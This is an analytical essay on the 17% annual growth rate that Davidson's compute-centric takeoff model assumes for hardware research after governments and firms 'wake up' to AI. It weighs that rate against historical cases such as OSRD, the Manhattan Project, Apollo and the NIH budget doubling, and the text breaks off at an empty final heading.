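# How fast chip research could be expanded once governments and firms push hard on AI

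## The question and the forecasting model behind it

Hardware research is the work of making better computer chips. It includes designing them, finding materials for them, and developing the processes and machines that manufacture them. Better chips make computation cheaper, and artificial intelligence (AI) runs on computation. Suppose governments, large firms and investors all wanted better AI chips as soon as possible, and money was no longer the obstacle. How fast could the research effort grow? Even if budgets doubled overnight, it would take longer to double the number of people who know how to develop a chip-making process and the number of laboratories for them to work in.

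The question comes from forecasts of AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from being able to do a modest share of human mental work to being able to do all of it. Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), estimates how long that period would last. For this, Davidson needed a growth rate for the people and equipment in hardware research once powerful actors push hard on AI, and he settled on about 17% a year. That number is an input to a simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, and is hard to interpret without knowing how the simulation uses it.

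### The Full Takeoff Model

Training is the long computation that produces an AI system. Davidson assumes that some amount of computation, possibly an enormous one, would have been enough to train an AI capable of all cognitive tasks even with the algorithms of 2020. Better algorithms reduce the amount needed. He can therefore measure hardware and software on one scale, called effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. The unit of computation is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. If one FLOP used with 2025 software achieves as much as ten FLOP used with 2020 software, it counts as ten FLOP of effective compute.

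For the largest training run at any given time, this gives a product of three factors:

effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on computation

Doubling any one factor doubles the result. Hardware research drives the middle factor, since a better chip lets the same budget buy more operations.

The simulation advances in small time steps. At each step it multiplies the three factors to get effective compute, looks up what share of cognitive tasks an AI trained with that much could perform, and calculates how far each factor rises before the next step. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the core consists of three production functions, which are formulas that calculate output from inputs. There is one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research, and all three take capital, labour and effective compute as inputs.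 Another formula, fitted to past data, converts accumulated hardware research into FLOP per dollar.

The production functions include a parameter for how well more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. A thousand extra chip designers, human or artificial, are of limited use if they all have to share one machine to test their ideas. Davidson therefore assigns a fixed share of hardware research tasks to equipment, and neither people nor AI systems can take these over. His "wild guess" was that unlimited AI labour with no additional equipment would speed up hardware research about a hundredfold.

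The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* describe the resulting feedback loop, in which better AI automates more tasks, hardware progress speeds up, computation gets cheaper, and AI improves again. Human research effort drives the loop from outside and matters most while AI can do little of the work. Epoch AI, the research institute that coded the model and ran its simulations, introduced a website in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* where readers can try other inputs.

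The model's main output is takeoff time, the number of years between when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and when it could readily automate all of them. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely, or that the brain does. For a plumber, working out where a leak comes from is a cognitive task, but tightening a pipe mostly isn't. The model weights each task by how much people earned doing it in 2020. AI could "readily" automate a task if organisations would find the necessary engineering and reorganisation profitable and could complete it within a year if they made it a priority. Automation also requires enough computing power to run as many copies of the AI as it takes to replace everyone who does the task, so a single excellent AI translator that occupied a whole data centre would not have automated translation.

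Takeoff time therefore measures what AI could do, whether or not employers use it. Davidson concedes that the 20% starting threshold is fairly arbitrary. A single success such as automated driving could be enough to reach a 5% threshold, and by 50% the world might already be unrecognizable.

He calculates takeoff time like travel time, from a distance and a speed. The distance is how many times more effective compute it takes to train the 100% AI than the 20% AI, which he very tentatively put at 10,000. The speed is the growth rate of effective compute. Hardware research affects the speed, because the faster it expands, the sooner FLOP per dollar starts to rise more quickly.

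### Wake-up

Davidson expected a sudden push because he believed that AI well short of full automation could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to the world economy, while investment in AI hardware and software was in the tens of billions when he wrote. He reasoned that investment would rise as fast as it could once the governments of powerful nations, their militaries and the leaders of large technology companies grasped this. He calls that moment "wake up". It might follow from impressive demonstrations that attract outside investors, or from AI companies reinvesting what they earn.

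In the Full Takeoff Model, wake-up is the point at which governments and firms start to push hard on AI, and it happens when AI can readily automate about 6% of cognitive tasks. Before then, investment grows at roughly its recent pace. At wake-up, it switches to faster growth rates that Davidson chose in advance. For people and equipment in hardware research, the rate rises from about 4% a year to about 17%. Software research and spending on training runs each have their own new rates.

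Davidson's summary, as published by Open Philanthropy, gives two values for the threshold, 6% and 3%. The 6% figure is better attested, because he calls it his current best guess where he explains how the model works and describes the switch, while 3% appears in a footnote. He roughly estimates world output at $100 trillion a year and labour's share at about half, so 6% of tasks corresponds to about $3 trillion of work a year. Because the threshold concerns what AI could readily do, AI companies' revenues and employment statistics would not directly show that AI had crossed it.

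Takeoff, as defined above, begins only at 20%. In a typical simulation run, hardware research has already been expanding at the faster rate for some time by then.

The switch is crude, and Davidson described his assumptions about investment before and after it as "hacky". The model does not represent firms deciding whether hiring more engineers would be profitable. At wake-up, research effort starts growing at a different rate, but its level does not jump. Davidson worried that this was too cautious, since he found it plausible that annual spending would more than double at once before settling into slower growth, though he also doubted that the field could use so much money well so quickly. A later model, *GATE* (2025), represents the difficulty of rapid expansion more directly, by including a cost for adjusting the stock of computing and other capital.

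Hardware research grows faster than the rest of the economy only until it reaches a ceiling, which is 1% of world output in the summary and 3% in Davidson's longer *Takeoff speeds report*. The 3% ceiling was about 35 times the spending at the time, which left room for about twenty years of growth at 17%.

Because the rate is set by hand, running the simulation cannot show whether the rate is right. Evidence for it has to come from outside the model.

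### What counts as a research input

The 17% covers human labour and capital other than AI. This includes the scientists, engineers and technicians who design chips and develop ways of making them, as well as their laboratories, instruments and the tools they use to try out new manufacturing steps. Davidson drew his evidence mostly from research budgets, which also pay for the silicon wafers and chemicals that experiments use up.

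Research input, as counted here, excludes AI systems that do research. If an AI assistant finishes in an hour what used to take a chip designer a week, far more research gets done, but the input is still one designer and her equipment.

Davidson separates growth in people and equipment from the contribution of AI because they have different causes. People and equipment grow at a preset rate of 17%, while the simulation calculates AI's contribution, which rises with effective compute. The model multiplies the two, so if additional people and equipment double the inputs to hardware research and AI automation doubles them again, the total is four times what it was. Including AI labour in the 17% would count it twice. The separation also helps with estimation. Past research programmes expanded without AI researchers, so their records can inform an estimate for people and equipment but would be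 a poor guide to the combined total.

The separation is imperfect. Once AI speeds up the whole economy, machinery and buildings accumulate faster, and in the model the capital going into hardware research then grows somewhat faster than 17%. The preset rate is easiest to understand as the rate at which the research effort would grow if AI developers used their systems to impress investors and ministers, but nobody ever put those systems to work.

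Which research one includes also matters. Davidson counted all semiconductor research and development, about $80 billion in 2022. He could have counted only research on chips designed for AI, which he thought came to perhaps a few billion dollars, or all research on computing and electronics, roughly $400 billion. He suggested that the narrow field matters more over short periods, when engineers can adapt existing manufacturing processes to AI, and the broad one over long periods, when progress may require entirely new kinds of computer. The choice affects what growth rate is believable, because a small field can double by drawing people from neighbouring fields, while a larger one has fewer neighbouring fields to draw from.

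Spending on chip research is easy to confuse with spending on chip factories and purchases of AI chips. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* lists the three separately. Its figures, from around 2021 and 2022, are about $70 billion for semiconductor research, $130 billion for the industry's capital spending and $20 billion for the AI chip market. These figures are now out of date, especially the last.

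The three flows affect effective compute differently. A new factory mainly raises the number of chips in the world, while research raises what each chip can do. Davidson makes the same division as a simplification, using worldwide spending on computation as a proxy for the number of chips and FLOP per dollar as a proxy for the computation each one delivers. Purchases determine who gets the chips. A company that bought most of a manufacturer's output for one training run would immediately raise that run's effective compute without increasing the world's supply of chips or researchers.

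So a record year for AI chip sales, or a wave of factory announcements, is weak evidence about hardware research, although some of the revenue may later pay for it. The same machine can count as research or manufacturing equipment, depending on its use. A lithography scanner, which prints circuit patterns onto silicon, is a research input when engineers use it to develop a new process, but manufacturing capacity when it makes chips for customers.

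### How to read the growth rates

A research budget can grow without much more research taking place. Suppose a firm raises its budget from $100 million to $130 million while salaries and equipment prices rise by 10%. The budget has grown 30% in nominal terms but only about 18% in real terms, because 130 divided by 110 is 1.18. The difference would matter more than usual after wake-up, when many employers would be bidding for the same engineers and part of the new money would go into higher pay for people already in the field.

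Davidson forecasts real inputs, adjusted for quality so that a newcomer counts for less than an experienced specialist. He corrected his historical data on semiconductor industry spending for general inflation, but this does not fully remove the effect of rising pay. If engineers' salaries rise faster than other prices, inflation-adjusted spending will grow faster than the number of engineers.

The other convention is that Davidson's rates are continuous (he calls them instantaneous), so growth compounds at every moment instead of once a year. A quantity growing at a continuous rate g becomes e^(gt) times as large after t years, where e is about 2.718. At 17%, it grows by a factor of e^0.17, or about 1.185, in one year, which is yearly growth of 18.5%. It doubles in about 4.1 years, the natural logarithm of 2 divided by 0.17.

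The attraction of continuous rates is that when quantities multiply, their growth rates add:

growth of effective compute = growth of software efficiency + growth of FLOP per dollar + growth of dollars spent

This is only approximately true for yearly percentages, and the approximation gets worse as growth gets faster. For example, a continuous rate of 40% is a yearly rate of 49%. Davidson is not quite consistent about doubling times. His summary pairs 17% with a doubling in about four years, which fits, but his longer report pairs it with about 3.5 years, which would require a continuous rate of nearly 20%.

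## How the 17% estimate was reached

In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson collected growth rates from times when research was expanding, noted roughly what each one suggested, and chose 17% because it seemed reasonable given all of them. He used no formula, and in the summary that Open Philanthropy published, he calls this "eye-balling". He describes his estimates of investment after wake-up as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data", and says that one significant figure would suit them better than the two he reports, which would round 17% to 20%.

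### The cases Davidson compared

The largest group of cases comes from the US federal government, which deliberately expanded research during and after the Second World War. Davidson used its record to judge how quickly a determined government can build up research. He thought the financial incentive would be greater after wake-up than it was then. But hardware research would start from a higher level, which makes fast percentage growth harder. He treated the federal record as weak evidence for growth of 10 to 30% a year.

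The semiconductor industry's own research spending grew about 10% a year at first, slowing gradually to about 4% between 2000 and 2020. Here too, the incentive after wake-up would be much stronger but the starting level much higher, and Davidson wasn't sure what the combined effect would be. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, an economics paper, estimates that research effort in other fields grew by 2% to 10% a year. Davidson expected growth in hardware research to reach at least the upper end of that range.

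He also looked at how quickly hardware companies expand research when demand for their products is strong. The companies, all with fast-growing revenues, were ASML, the Dutch manufacturer of lithography machines; Nvidia, which designs most AI chips; and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. He took them as weak evidence for a figure of about 20%, because he expected demand to be even stronger after wake-up.

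Davidson's last case is the Covid-19 pandemic. Between January and June 2020, the number of papers about the disease grew almost a hundredfold. The field started out very small, and he doubted that the newcomers contributed nearly as much as established experts. Still, the episode raised his opinion of how able and willing scientists are to change fields.

| Case | Period | Growth per year | Total growth | What Davidson took from it |
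|---|---|---|---|---|
| US defence research | 1950–62 | 15% | 6-fold | Weak pull towards 10–30%, from all four federal cases together |
| US civilian research | 1950–66 | 17% | 15-fold | As above; total research probably grew more slowly |
| US space research | 1954–66 | 36% | 75-fold | As above; small starting level |
| All US federal research | 1937–53 | 11% | 6-fold | As above; he calls the figure "sketchy" |
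| Semiconductor research | Early years to 2020 | 10%, slowing to about 4% | – | Unsure |
| Other research fields | Various | 2–10% | – | Hardware research should reach the upper end or beyond |
| ASML | 2016–21 | 17% | 2.3-fold | Weak pull towards about 20%, from all the companies together |
| Nvidia | 2016–21 | 19% | 2.6-fold | As above |
| Nvidia | 2005–21 | 14% | 9-fold | As above |
| TSMC | Recent years | 4–5% | – | As above; its capital spending grew much faster |
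| Covid-19 papers | January–June 2020 | – | Almost 100-fold | Scientists can and will switch fields |

Davidson's rates are continuous, so total growth is e^(rate × years). Space research growing at 36% a year for 12 years reaches e^4.32, or about 75 times its starting level. If the 36% were compounded once a year, research would reach 40 times its starting level.

The model allows hardware research to grow at 17% a year for twenty years, which would multiply it by 30. No case in the table sustained a similar rate for that long. The closest in rate and length is civilian research, which grew at 17% a year for 16 years, but that figure combines many sectors, and some could have grown quickly while others did not grow at all. The fastest company rates cover only five years, and Nvidia's rate over the longer period is noticeably lower.

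### From the cases to a central guess

Davidson doesn't say how he weighed the cases. For chip production, he averaged the midpoints of three ranges. Doing the same here would have given about 20%, which is both the midpoint of his federal range and his figure for the companies. The yearly rates in the table are lower, with a median between 14% and 15% if each range is counted at its midpoint. Davidson calls 17% "a little higher than the trends above", which is true of those rates, but the conclusions he drew from them average about 20%.

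Demand is one of Davidson's two reasons for going above the trends. Suppose an AI developer is about to spend $1 trillion on computation for a single training run. If chips delivered twice as much computation per dollar, the same run would cost $500 billion, so it would be worth spending up to $500 billion on the research needed to double it. That is about seven times what the whole semiconductor industry spent on research when he wrote. The example only works if the better chips arrive before the training run, but it shows why he thought willingness to pay would not be the limit.

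Davidson's other reason is the supply of people. He believed that enough highly skilled people work in finance, physics and other areas of materials science for the field to double every three to four years. This argument matters more than the one about demand, because the question is how fast research can grow when money is plentiful. But he develops it less, and doesn't estimate how many such people there are, how many would move, or how long they would take to become useful.

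Growth of 17% a year is about 3.4 to 4.3 times as fast as growth before wake-up, depending on which of his figures one uses for the earlier rate. He reports growth of about 4% a year for 2000 to 2020, but elsewhere gives the recent rate as 5%, which is also his forecast for the years before wake-up. Research spending doubles every 14 to 17 years at these rates, and about every four years at 17%.

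In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson first states his central guess as a 3.5-year doubling time, which corresponds to annual growth of nearly 20%, not 17%. His argument about the supply of people implies doubling every three to four years, or growth of 17 to 23%, so the 17% he put into the model is at the slow end of that range. A reader who trusts his reasoning more than his conversion should probably use 20%. After ten years, research effort would be 5.5 times its original level at the lower rate and 7.2 times at the higher one, a noticeable difference but small compared with his uncertainty about the rate.

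### The range from 8% to 35%

Davidson would be surprised by growth below 8% or above 35%, which are roughly half and double his central guess of 17%. He attaches no probability to this range, so it isn't a confidence interval.

The range is wider than it sounds because growth compounds. Starting from $80 billion a year, research spending after ten years would be about $180 billion at 8%, $440 billion at 17%, and more than $2.6 trillion at 35%. The last figure exceeds world spending on all research when Davidson wrote, which he put at about $2 trillion.

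For the lower bound, he argues that 8% growth is not unusual for a research field even in ordinary times, so a field that governments and large firms are desperate to expand should manage at least that. But 8% is near the top of the 2 to 10% range he cites for other fields, and semiconductor research had been growing at only 4% for two decades. That slow growth might reflect modest demand, which wake-up would fix, but it might also reflect how hard it is to expand a large and specialised field, which would make 8% less safe as a minimum.

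The upper bound is based mainly on the space programme. Space research grew at 36% a year from a small starting level, and Davidson doubted that semiconductor research could grow faster from a large one. Growth of 35% would also mean doubling the field in two years, which he considered "a pretty tall order". This seems to conflict with his remark that spending might more than double at once after wake-up, but the two are compatible if the bound applies to growth sustained over many years. An immediate doubling followed by ten years at 17% would average about 24% a year, well inside the range.

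### Whether the cases favour fast growth

Davidson chose companies whose revenues were rising quickly and a government that was deliberately building up research. Some selection like this makes sense, because he wanted to know how research grows when companies or governments push hard. But choosing cases because their research grew quickly would leave out places where they pushed hard and research still grew slowly.

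TSMC may be an example. By Davidson's figures, its revenue grew at 14% a year from 2011 to 2021 and at 29% from 2019 to 2021, yet its research grew at only 4 to 5% because the company put its money into production capacity instead. So strong demand for chips doesn't always produce rapid growth in chip research, even at a company that can afford it. The most recent growth rates for ASML, Nvidia and TSMC average between 13% and 14%. Davidson settles on about 20%, higher than any of the three rates, because he expects demand to be even stronger after wake-up.

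Companies can also grow by hiring from their competitors, which a whole field cannot do. Davidson mentions this about TSMC when he estimates growth in chip production, but not when he discusses research. If an engineer leaves one chip designer for another, the second company's research grows and the industry's total stays the same. ASML and Nvidia expanded their research by 17 to 19% a year while, by his estimate, research across the industry grew by about 4 to 5%. Their growth is good evidence that chip companies will pay for rapid expansion, but much weaker evidence that the industry as a whole could find the people.

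Small starting levels cause a similar problem. If semiconductor research grew as much as US space research did, it would go from $80 billion a year to $6 trillion, three times the world's total research spending. The 17% growth in civilian research may share this weakness, because NASA is a civilian agency and part of that growth presumably came from the space programme.

Davidson says of the federal cases that growth is easier from a low level, and he builds the same idea into his simulations in the summary that Open Philanthropy published. When he varies the model's inputs at random, he tends to pair faster growth in investment with scenarios in which AI takes less computation to develop. In those scenarios the push begins earlier, while investment is still low. However, he doesn't calculate how much to lower the historical rates for a field as large as semiconductor research.

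The measures of growth also differ. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* measures research effort by dividing spending by the salary of a highly skilled worker, so rising pay doesn't count as growth. The government and company figures correct only for inflation. Davidson is forecasting actual quantities of people and equipment, so the paper's 2 to 10% range is closest to what he wants to measure, and most of that range is far below 17%. He thought figures corrected only for inflation would be slightly higher than the paper's, so the difference in measures explains at most a small part of the gap.

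All of these corrections lower the estimate. However, Davidson was forecasting growth under a larger incentive than any of his cases involved, which supports his estimate. His cases show that programmes and companies can grow at 17% for five to sixteen years. They make 17% plausible but somewhat optimistic for an entire field that already spends $80 billion a year.

### The ceiling on spending

The *Takeoff speeds report* sets a ceiling of 3% of world output, or about $2.5 trillion a year. Davidson started from the semiconductor industry's revenue, about $550 billion, and its research spending, about $70 billion. He assumed that revenue might eventually approach $30 trillion, because once AI systems do much of the work that people do now, a large part of the money now spent on wages could go to renting the chips that run them. Keeping research in the same proportion to revenue gave him $5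 trillion, which he halved because the world's total research spending was only about $2 trillion.

This calculation has two problems. Davidson gives the ratio of revenue to research as six, but 550 divided by 70 is almost eight. With the correct ratio, revenue of $30 trillion would support about $3.8 trillion of research. The $30 trillion also seems to be left over from an earlier draft. The passage on chip spending that he refers back to now puts the limit at 10% of world output, or about $10 trillion, but the question "Why 30%?" still follows it. With revenue of $10 trillion and the correct ratio, research would reach about $1.3 trillion, or 1.5% of world output, which is closer to the 1% ceiling in his summary than to the 3% in the longer report.

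These discrepancies have little effect on the early years after wake-up. Starting from $70 billion and growing at 17% a year, research spending would take about 21 years to reach $2.5 trillion, 17 years to reach $1.3 trillion, and 15 years to reach 1% of world output. At 35%, it would reach even the highest of these ceilings in about ten years.

The halved ceiling is still higher than the world's total research spending at the time. Even if every existing scientist moved into chips, hardware research would not approach it unless the world also did far more research than it does now. Davidson's argument that skilled people can switch from other fields is much stronger for the first few doublings than for the last ones.

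### What the 17% is a percentage of

The model applies the 17% to all semiconductor research, rather than to the narrower field of AI chips or the wider field of computing and electronics. Davidson had no direct figure for research on AI chips. He knew that Nvidia spent about $4 billion on research in 2021 and had around 80% of the market for AI chips, but not how much of the $4 billion went to AI. He put computing and electronics at about a fifth of the world's research spending. He also mentioned materials science as a possible base, but gave no figure for it.

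The same growth rate produces very different absolute increases in fields of different sizes. In the table below, Nvidia's entire research budget stands in for spending on AI chip research.

| Field | Starting level | Added in the first year at 17% | Years of growth before $2.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | about $4 billion | $0.7 billion | 38 |
| All semiconductors | about $80 billion | $15 billion | 20 |
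| Computing and electronics | about $400 billion | $74 billion | 11 |

Growing semiconductor research spending by 17% would add nearly four times Nvidia's 2021 research budget in the first year. For computing and electronics, the first year's increase would be almost as large as all existing semiconductor research. One can't sensibly apply 17% to whichever field one prefers, because a rate that looks ambitious for computing and electronics may be too cautious for AI chips. Davidson expected that AI chip research had been growing faster than semiconductor research overall.

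Davidson thought the narrow field matters more at first and the wide field later, so he accepted that a model using the semiconductor total throughout might underestimate short-term progress and overestimate long-term progress.

The semiconductor total is still a reasonable compromise. Davidson used semiconductor research spending to estimate how strongly research raises FLOP per dollar, so if he took only the growth rate from another field, the model would combine growth in one kind of research with results from another. The total also covers design, manufacturing processes and equipment, and a chip can't improve for long if only one of these does. But 17% growth is harder to achieve for the whole industry than for AI chips alone, because the industry would have to find another $15 billion worth of researchers and equipment in the first year, and more each year after.

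### What a reviewer said

*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* makes detailed criticisms of Davidson's work, but none concerns the growth of hardware research. The reviewer found the work thought-provoking and "close to the best" that such an analysis can achieve, but read only the summaries closely and skimmed most of the rest, including the part with the 17% estimate, so the lack of criticism doesn't imply agreement with it. The most serious criticisms concern how much more computation full automation needs than partial automation, whether developers can make up for a smaller training run by letting an AI think for longer, and how hardware and software progress combine.

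The reviewer's broader complaint that nobody had checked the model against reality does apply to the 17%. The reviewer suggested starting the simulation in 2012 and comparing its output with the next ten years. This could test other parts of the model, but it would barely test the 17%, because that rate only takes effect after wake-up.

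## How fast government crash programmes grew

Davidson's growth rates for federal research cover whole sectors, such as defence or space. The individual programmes within those sectors are more informative. Most of them started from almost nothing, and some spent most of their money on factories or rockets. Both facts matter for judging how fast chip research could grow.

### Wartime research

In early 1940 the US government paid for very little research outside its own laboratories, except in agriculture. That June, Vannevar Bush, president of the Carnegie Institution of Washington, persuaded President Roosevelt to set up a committee that would put civilian scientists to work on weapons. A year later it became part of a larger agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) describes how the committee of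 eight grew into an organisation of about 1,500 people. Its staff mostly awarded and supervised contracts, while tens of thousands of scientists did the research at universities and companies.

Spending by the US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) rose from $6.2 million in fiscal year 1940–41 to $39.6 million the next year and $142.5 million the year after. Inflation explains very little of this 23-fold growth. Gross and Sampat estimate that OSRD's total spending, $536 million by mid-1946, was ten to a hundred times what the whole federal government had previously invested in research, which implies a prewar level of roughly $5 million to $50 million.

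The growth ended quickly. *Office of Scientific Research and Development*, an encyclopedia article, gives a budget of $167 million for 1945. Subtracting that and the first three years' spending from the total leaves about $180 million for the other two years combined, so spending can't have gone much above $180 million in any year. One reason growth stopped is that atomic research moved to the army in 1943. Another may be that OSRD was running out of eminent scientists to enlist. By October 1941, two months before the attack on Pearl Harbor, its projects had involved 78% of the country's top physicists and 52% of its top chemists.

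OSRD could spend money this fast because it bought research from people and laboratories that already existed. In the summer of 1940 the committee surveyed universities' staff and facilities, then favoured the universities that needed the fewest additions. It could review a project within a week. Contractors usually started work weeks or months before signing a contract. The work was mostly applied, because there was no time to wait for basic research.

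The largest OSRD laboratory, the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed radar. According to the American Institute of Physics, it grew from 30 physicists in 1940 to almost 3,900 people by late 1945. That is 97% a year for five years, compounded continuously, although the first number covers only physicists and the second covers all staff. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which continued some of the Radiation Laboratory's work, gives a peak of 3,500 people and spending of close to $4 million a month.

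According to doc.surf's *MIT Radiation Laboratory*, the laboratory took physicists and other researchers from 69 universities, and most of the staff returned to academic work when it closed at the end of 1945. Much of its growth therefore took people away from other research. The laboratory is good evidence of how quickly a government can redirect scientists, but weaker evidence of how quickly a country can increase their number.

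Radar also shows why research spending should be counted separately from production. The laboratory received $106.8 million in contracts over its lifetime, while industry produced about $1.5 billion worth of equipment to its designs, roughly 14 times as much. A combined total for wartime radar would therefore consist almost entirely of manufacturing.

### One budget, many growth rates

The calculated growth rate of the OSRD budget varies widely with the starting point and which spending is counted. The table shows continuous growth rates, calculated from figures not adjusted for inflation. The last row includes $50 million of other federal research spending, which is the top of the prewar range and is held constant for simplicity.

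| What is counted | Period | Total growth | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSRD | 1940–41 to 1942–43 | 23-fold | 157% |
| OSRD | 1941–42 to 1942–43 | 3.6-fold | 128% |
| OSRD | 1940–41 to 1945 | 27-fold | 82% |
| OSRD | 1942–43 to 1945 | 1.2-fold | 8% |
| OSRD plus $50 million | 1940–41 to 1945 | 3.9-fold | 34% |

Starting two years later cuts the rate from 82% to 8%, because it leaves out the years when a new agency first spent substantial sums. Widening the base to include research the government already paid for cuts the rate from 82% to 34%, even though the additional dollars are the same. Davidson's figure for all federal research is only 11% a year from 1937 to 1953, partly because that period includes the end of the war and several years of peace.

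The last row is a better guide than the first for chip research, because semiconductor research is an established field that already employs most of the people who know how to do it. The first row shows how quickly a government can get a new agency going. Even the growth rate in the last row may be too high, since it leaves out the research that universities and companies were funding themselves before OSRD hired them.

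### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, is the usual example of a crash programme. Roosevelt gave tentative approval in January 1942 and final approval that December. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) puts the cost at $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, or about $22 billion in 2008 prices. The original estimate, for 1942 to 1944, was $148 million.

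Little of the Manhattan Project's spending went to research in the ordinary sense. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the total at $1.89 billion by the end of 1945. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, cost $74 million, and a separate item for research and development cost $70 million, which together make up less than 8% of the total. In a fuller version of the same accounts on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the historian Alex Wellerstein shows that the uranium works at Oak Ridge took 63% of the money and the plutonium works at Hanford took 21%.

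The research share could reasonably be put higher. Including Oak Ridge's own laboratory, which cost $27 million, would bring it to 9%. Some of the spending listed as plant also paid for experiments on an industrial scale, since the plants were the first of their kind and the army built several types at once because nobody knew which would work. A new chip-making process similarly needs a trial production line. Still, the two clearly scientific items add up to only about a quarter of what OSRD spent, which makes the Manhattan Project the smaller research programme.

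The Manhattan Project's speed came largely from construction. Wellerstein's staffing figures on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog show that building work at Oak Ridge and Hanford took about a year to reach full strength and peaked in early 1944, while Los Alamos never had more than a couple of thousand people. The Congressional Research Service says spending peaked in 1946, but Brookings says it peaked in 1944, two years after approval. The earlier date is more likely, because the Congressional Research Service also puts peak spending at 1% of the federal budget and 0.4% of national output. Those shares imply a federal budget of around 40% of output, which fits the height of the war and not the year after it.

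The Manhattan Project has no meaningful growth rate because it started from zero. *Reversing the Incredible Shrinking Energy R&D Budget* (Kammen and Nemet, Issues in Science and Technology, 2005) compares it with other large federal research programmes and gives a growth factor for all the others. The paper puts the project's peak-year spending at $10 billion in 2002 prices.

### Apollo

NASA, the US space agency, began work in 1959, and Congress funded the Apollo moon programme in 1961, after the Soviet Union put the first human into space. According to the Congressional Research Service, NASA's funding peaked five years later, in the 1966 fiscal year, at $4.5 billion, of which Apollo received $3 billion. In its peak year, Apollo took 0.4% of national output, the same as the Manhattan Project, but a larger share of the federal budget, at 2.2%. Funding was already falling when astronauts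 first landed on the moon in 1969.

Apollo cost $19.4 billion, or $98 billion in 2008 prices. The Saturn V rockets accounted for a third of that. Adding the two kinds of spacecraft they carried and the cost of operating the flights brings the share to 72%. Engineers had to design and test these machines as well as build enough of them for the missions, and the accounts don't separate the two kinds of work. Official statistics generally count the development of a new rocket as research and development, so Apollo's growth as a research programme includes a good deal of manufacturing.

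Kammen and Nemet report spending of $185 billion in 2002 prices between 1963 and 1972. This is much more than the Congressional Research Service reports, probably because they counted the entire space sector. Spending in their peak year was $23.8 billion, which they describe as an increase of $19.8 billion, so it must have grown sixfold from about $4 billion. If growth began from the 1962 level and peaked in 1966, this is about 45% a year. Davidson's rate for space research, measured from 1954, is 36%.

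### Energy research after the oil shock

After the 1973 Arab oil embargo, a fuel shortage affected every American driver, and President Carter called the effort to deal with it the moral equivalent of war. But by Kammen and Nemet's figures, federal spending on energy research only roughly tripled, from $2.5 billion to a peak of $7.8 billion in 2002 prices. If spending peaked in 1980, it grew 19% a year from 1974, and an earlier peak would mean faster growth. At its height the programme took 0.1% of national output, a quarter of the share that Apollo or the Manhattan Project reached.

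The government wanted energy research to provide more diverse sources of energy, at a price that would sell, with less damage to the environment, and these aims sometimes conflicted. The Congressional Research Service considers this an important difference from Apollo and the Manhattan Project. Another difference it cites is that private buyers would eventually have to choose the technology. Officials also funded large demonstration plants that some critics thought too elaborate and too remote from the market.

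Oil prices had fallen steeply by 1986, and the Reagan administration had little enthusiasm for the programme. Funding for most energy research dropped steadily through the 1980s. The government no longer wanted to pay for more energy researchers, and nothing in this history suggests that it had run short of them.

In *Reversing the Incredible Shrinking Energy R&D Budget*, Kammen and Nemet used such precedents to argue that energy research could grow quickly again. They sketched fivefold and tenfold increases by 2015, which would have required growth of roughly 15% and 21% a year, on either side of Davidson's 17%. Two years later, in *US energy research and development* (2007), they concluded that a rise of that size was "both warranted and feasible". But their starting budget was only $3.4 billion a year, and they judged feasibility by comparing budgets, without counting the scientists who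 would do the work.

They also tested whether large government programmes take resources away from other research, and found weak or no evidence that they do. Other federal research and private research both tended to be higher during such programmes. This gives some support to the idea that governments would add to chip research instead of just redirecting it, but it's a correlation between budgets. Money for other research could have risen in the same years for unrelated reasons, and some of it could have gone to higher salaries for the same scientists.

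### Doubling the National Institutes of Health

Between 1998 and 2003, Congress raised the annual budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of biomedical research, from about $14 billion to $27 billion. No war or embargo prompted the increase. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) studied what followed in *What if Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*

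The budget rose by 76% after adjustment for consumer prices, and by 66% after adjustment for the prices of biomedical research, which rose faster. These increases correspond to continuous growth rates of 11% and 10% a year, compared with about 3.4% a year over the previous decade. *Be Careful What You Wish For* (2008), a shorter article by the same authors in Issues in Science and Technology, gives the 66% increase as "about 12% per year", but that yearly rate corresponds to the 76% increase.

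The number of researchers grew much less than the budget. Freeman and Van Reenen report that senior life-science faculty increased by 13% during the doubling and postdoctoral researchers in the biological sciences by 18%. These counts include people whom NIH did not pay, and they exclude technicians and graduate students. NIH money also buys equipment and supplies, so the percentages need not match. Even so, the budget grew by two-thirds while the best-documented groups of researchers grew by less than a fifth, which is a reason not to treat Davidson's historical spending rates as rates of growth in people.

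It is also unclear whether the doubling produced more science. The number of biomedical publications from US laboratories kept rising steadily, with no obvious acceleration. Freeman and Van Reenen suspect that a slower increase would have achieved more, because disruption rises more than proportionally with the speed of expansion. In their example, setting up five new laboratories at once is more than five times as disruptive as setting up one.

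Congress then nearly froze the budget. By 2007 it was 11% below its 2004 level after correction for research prices, and NIH cut the number of principal investigators in its own laboratories by 9%. The authors explain the damage with a simple equation for the number of scientists in a field:

K(this year) = newcomers + (1 − δ) × K(last year)

Here K is the number of scientists and δ is the share who leave each year. If 5% leave each year, a field that isn't growing needs five newcomers a year for every 100 scientists, while a field growing by 18.5% a year, the yearly equivalent of Davidson's 17%, needs 23.5. After five years at that rate, the field would be 2.3 times its original size. If growth then stopped, it would need only a quarter as many newcomers as it had taken in the year before.

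The newcomers therefore carry most of the risk in a boom. A young engineer deciding whether to move into chip research after wake-up would have to guess how long the money will last, and the history of these programmes would give her little reason to expect it to last long.

### Large budgets and small ones

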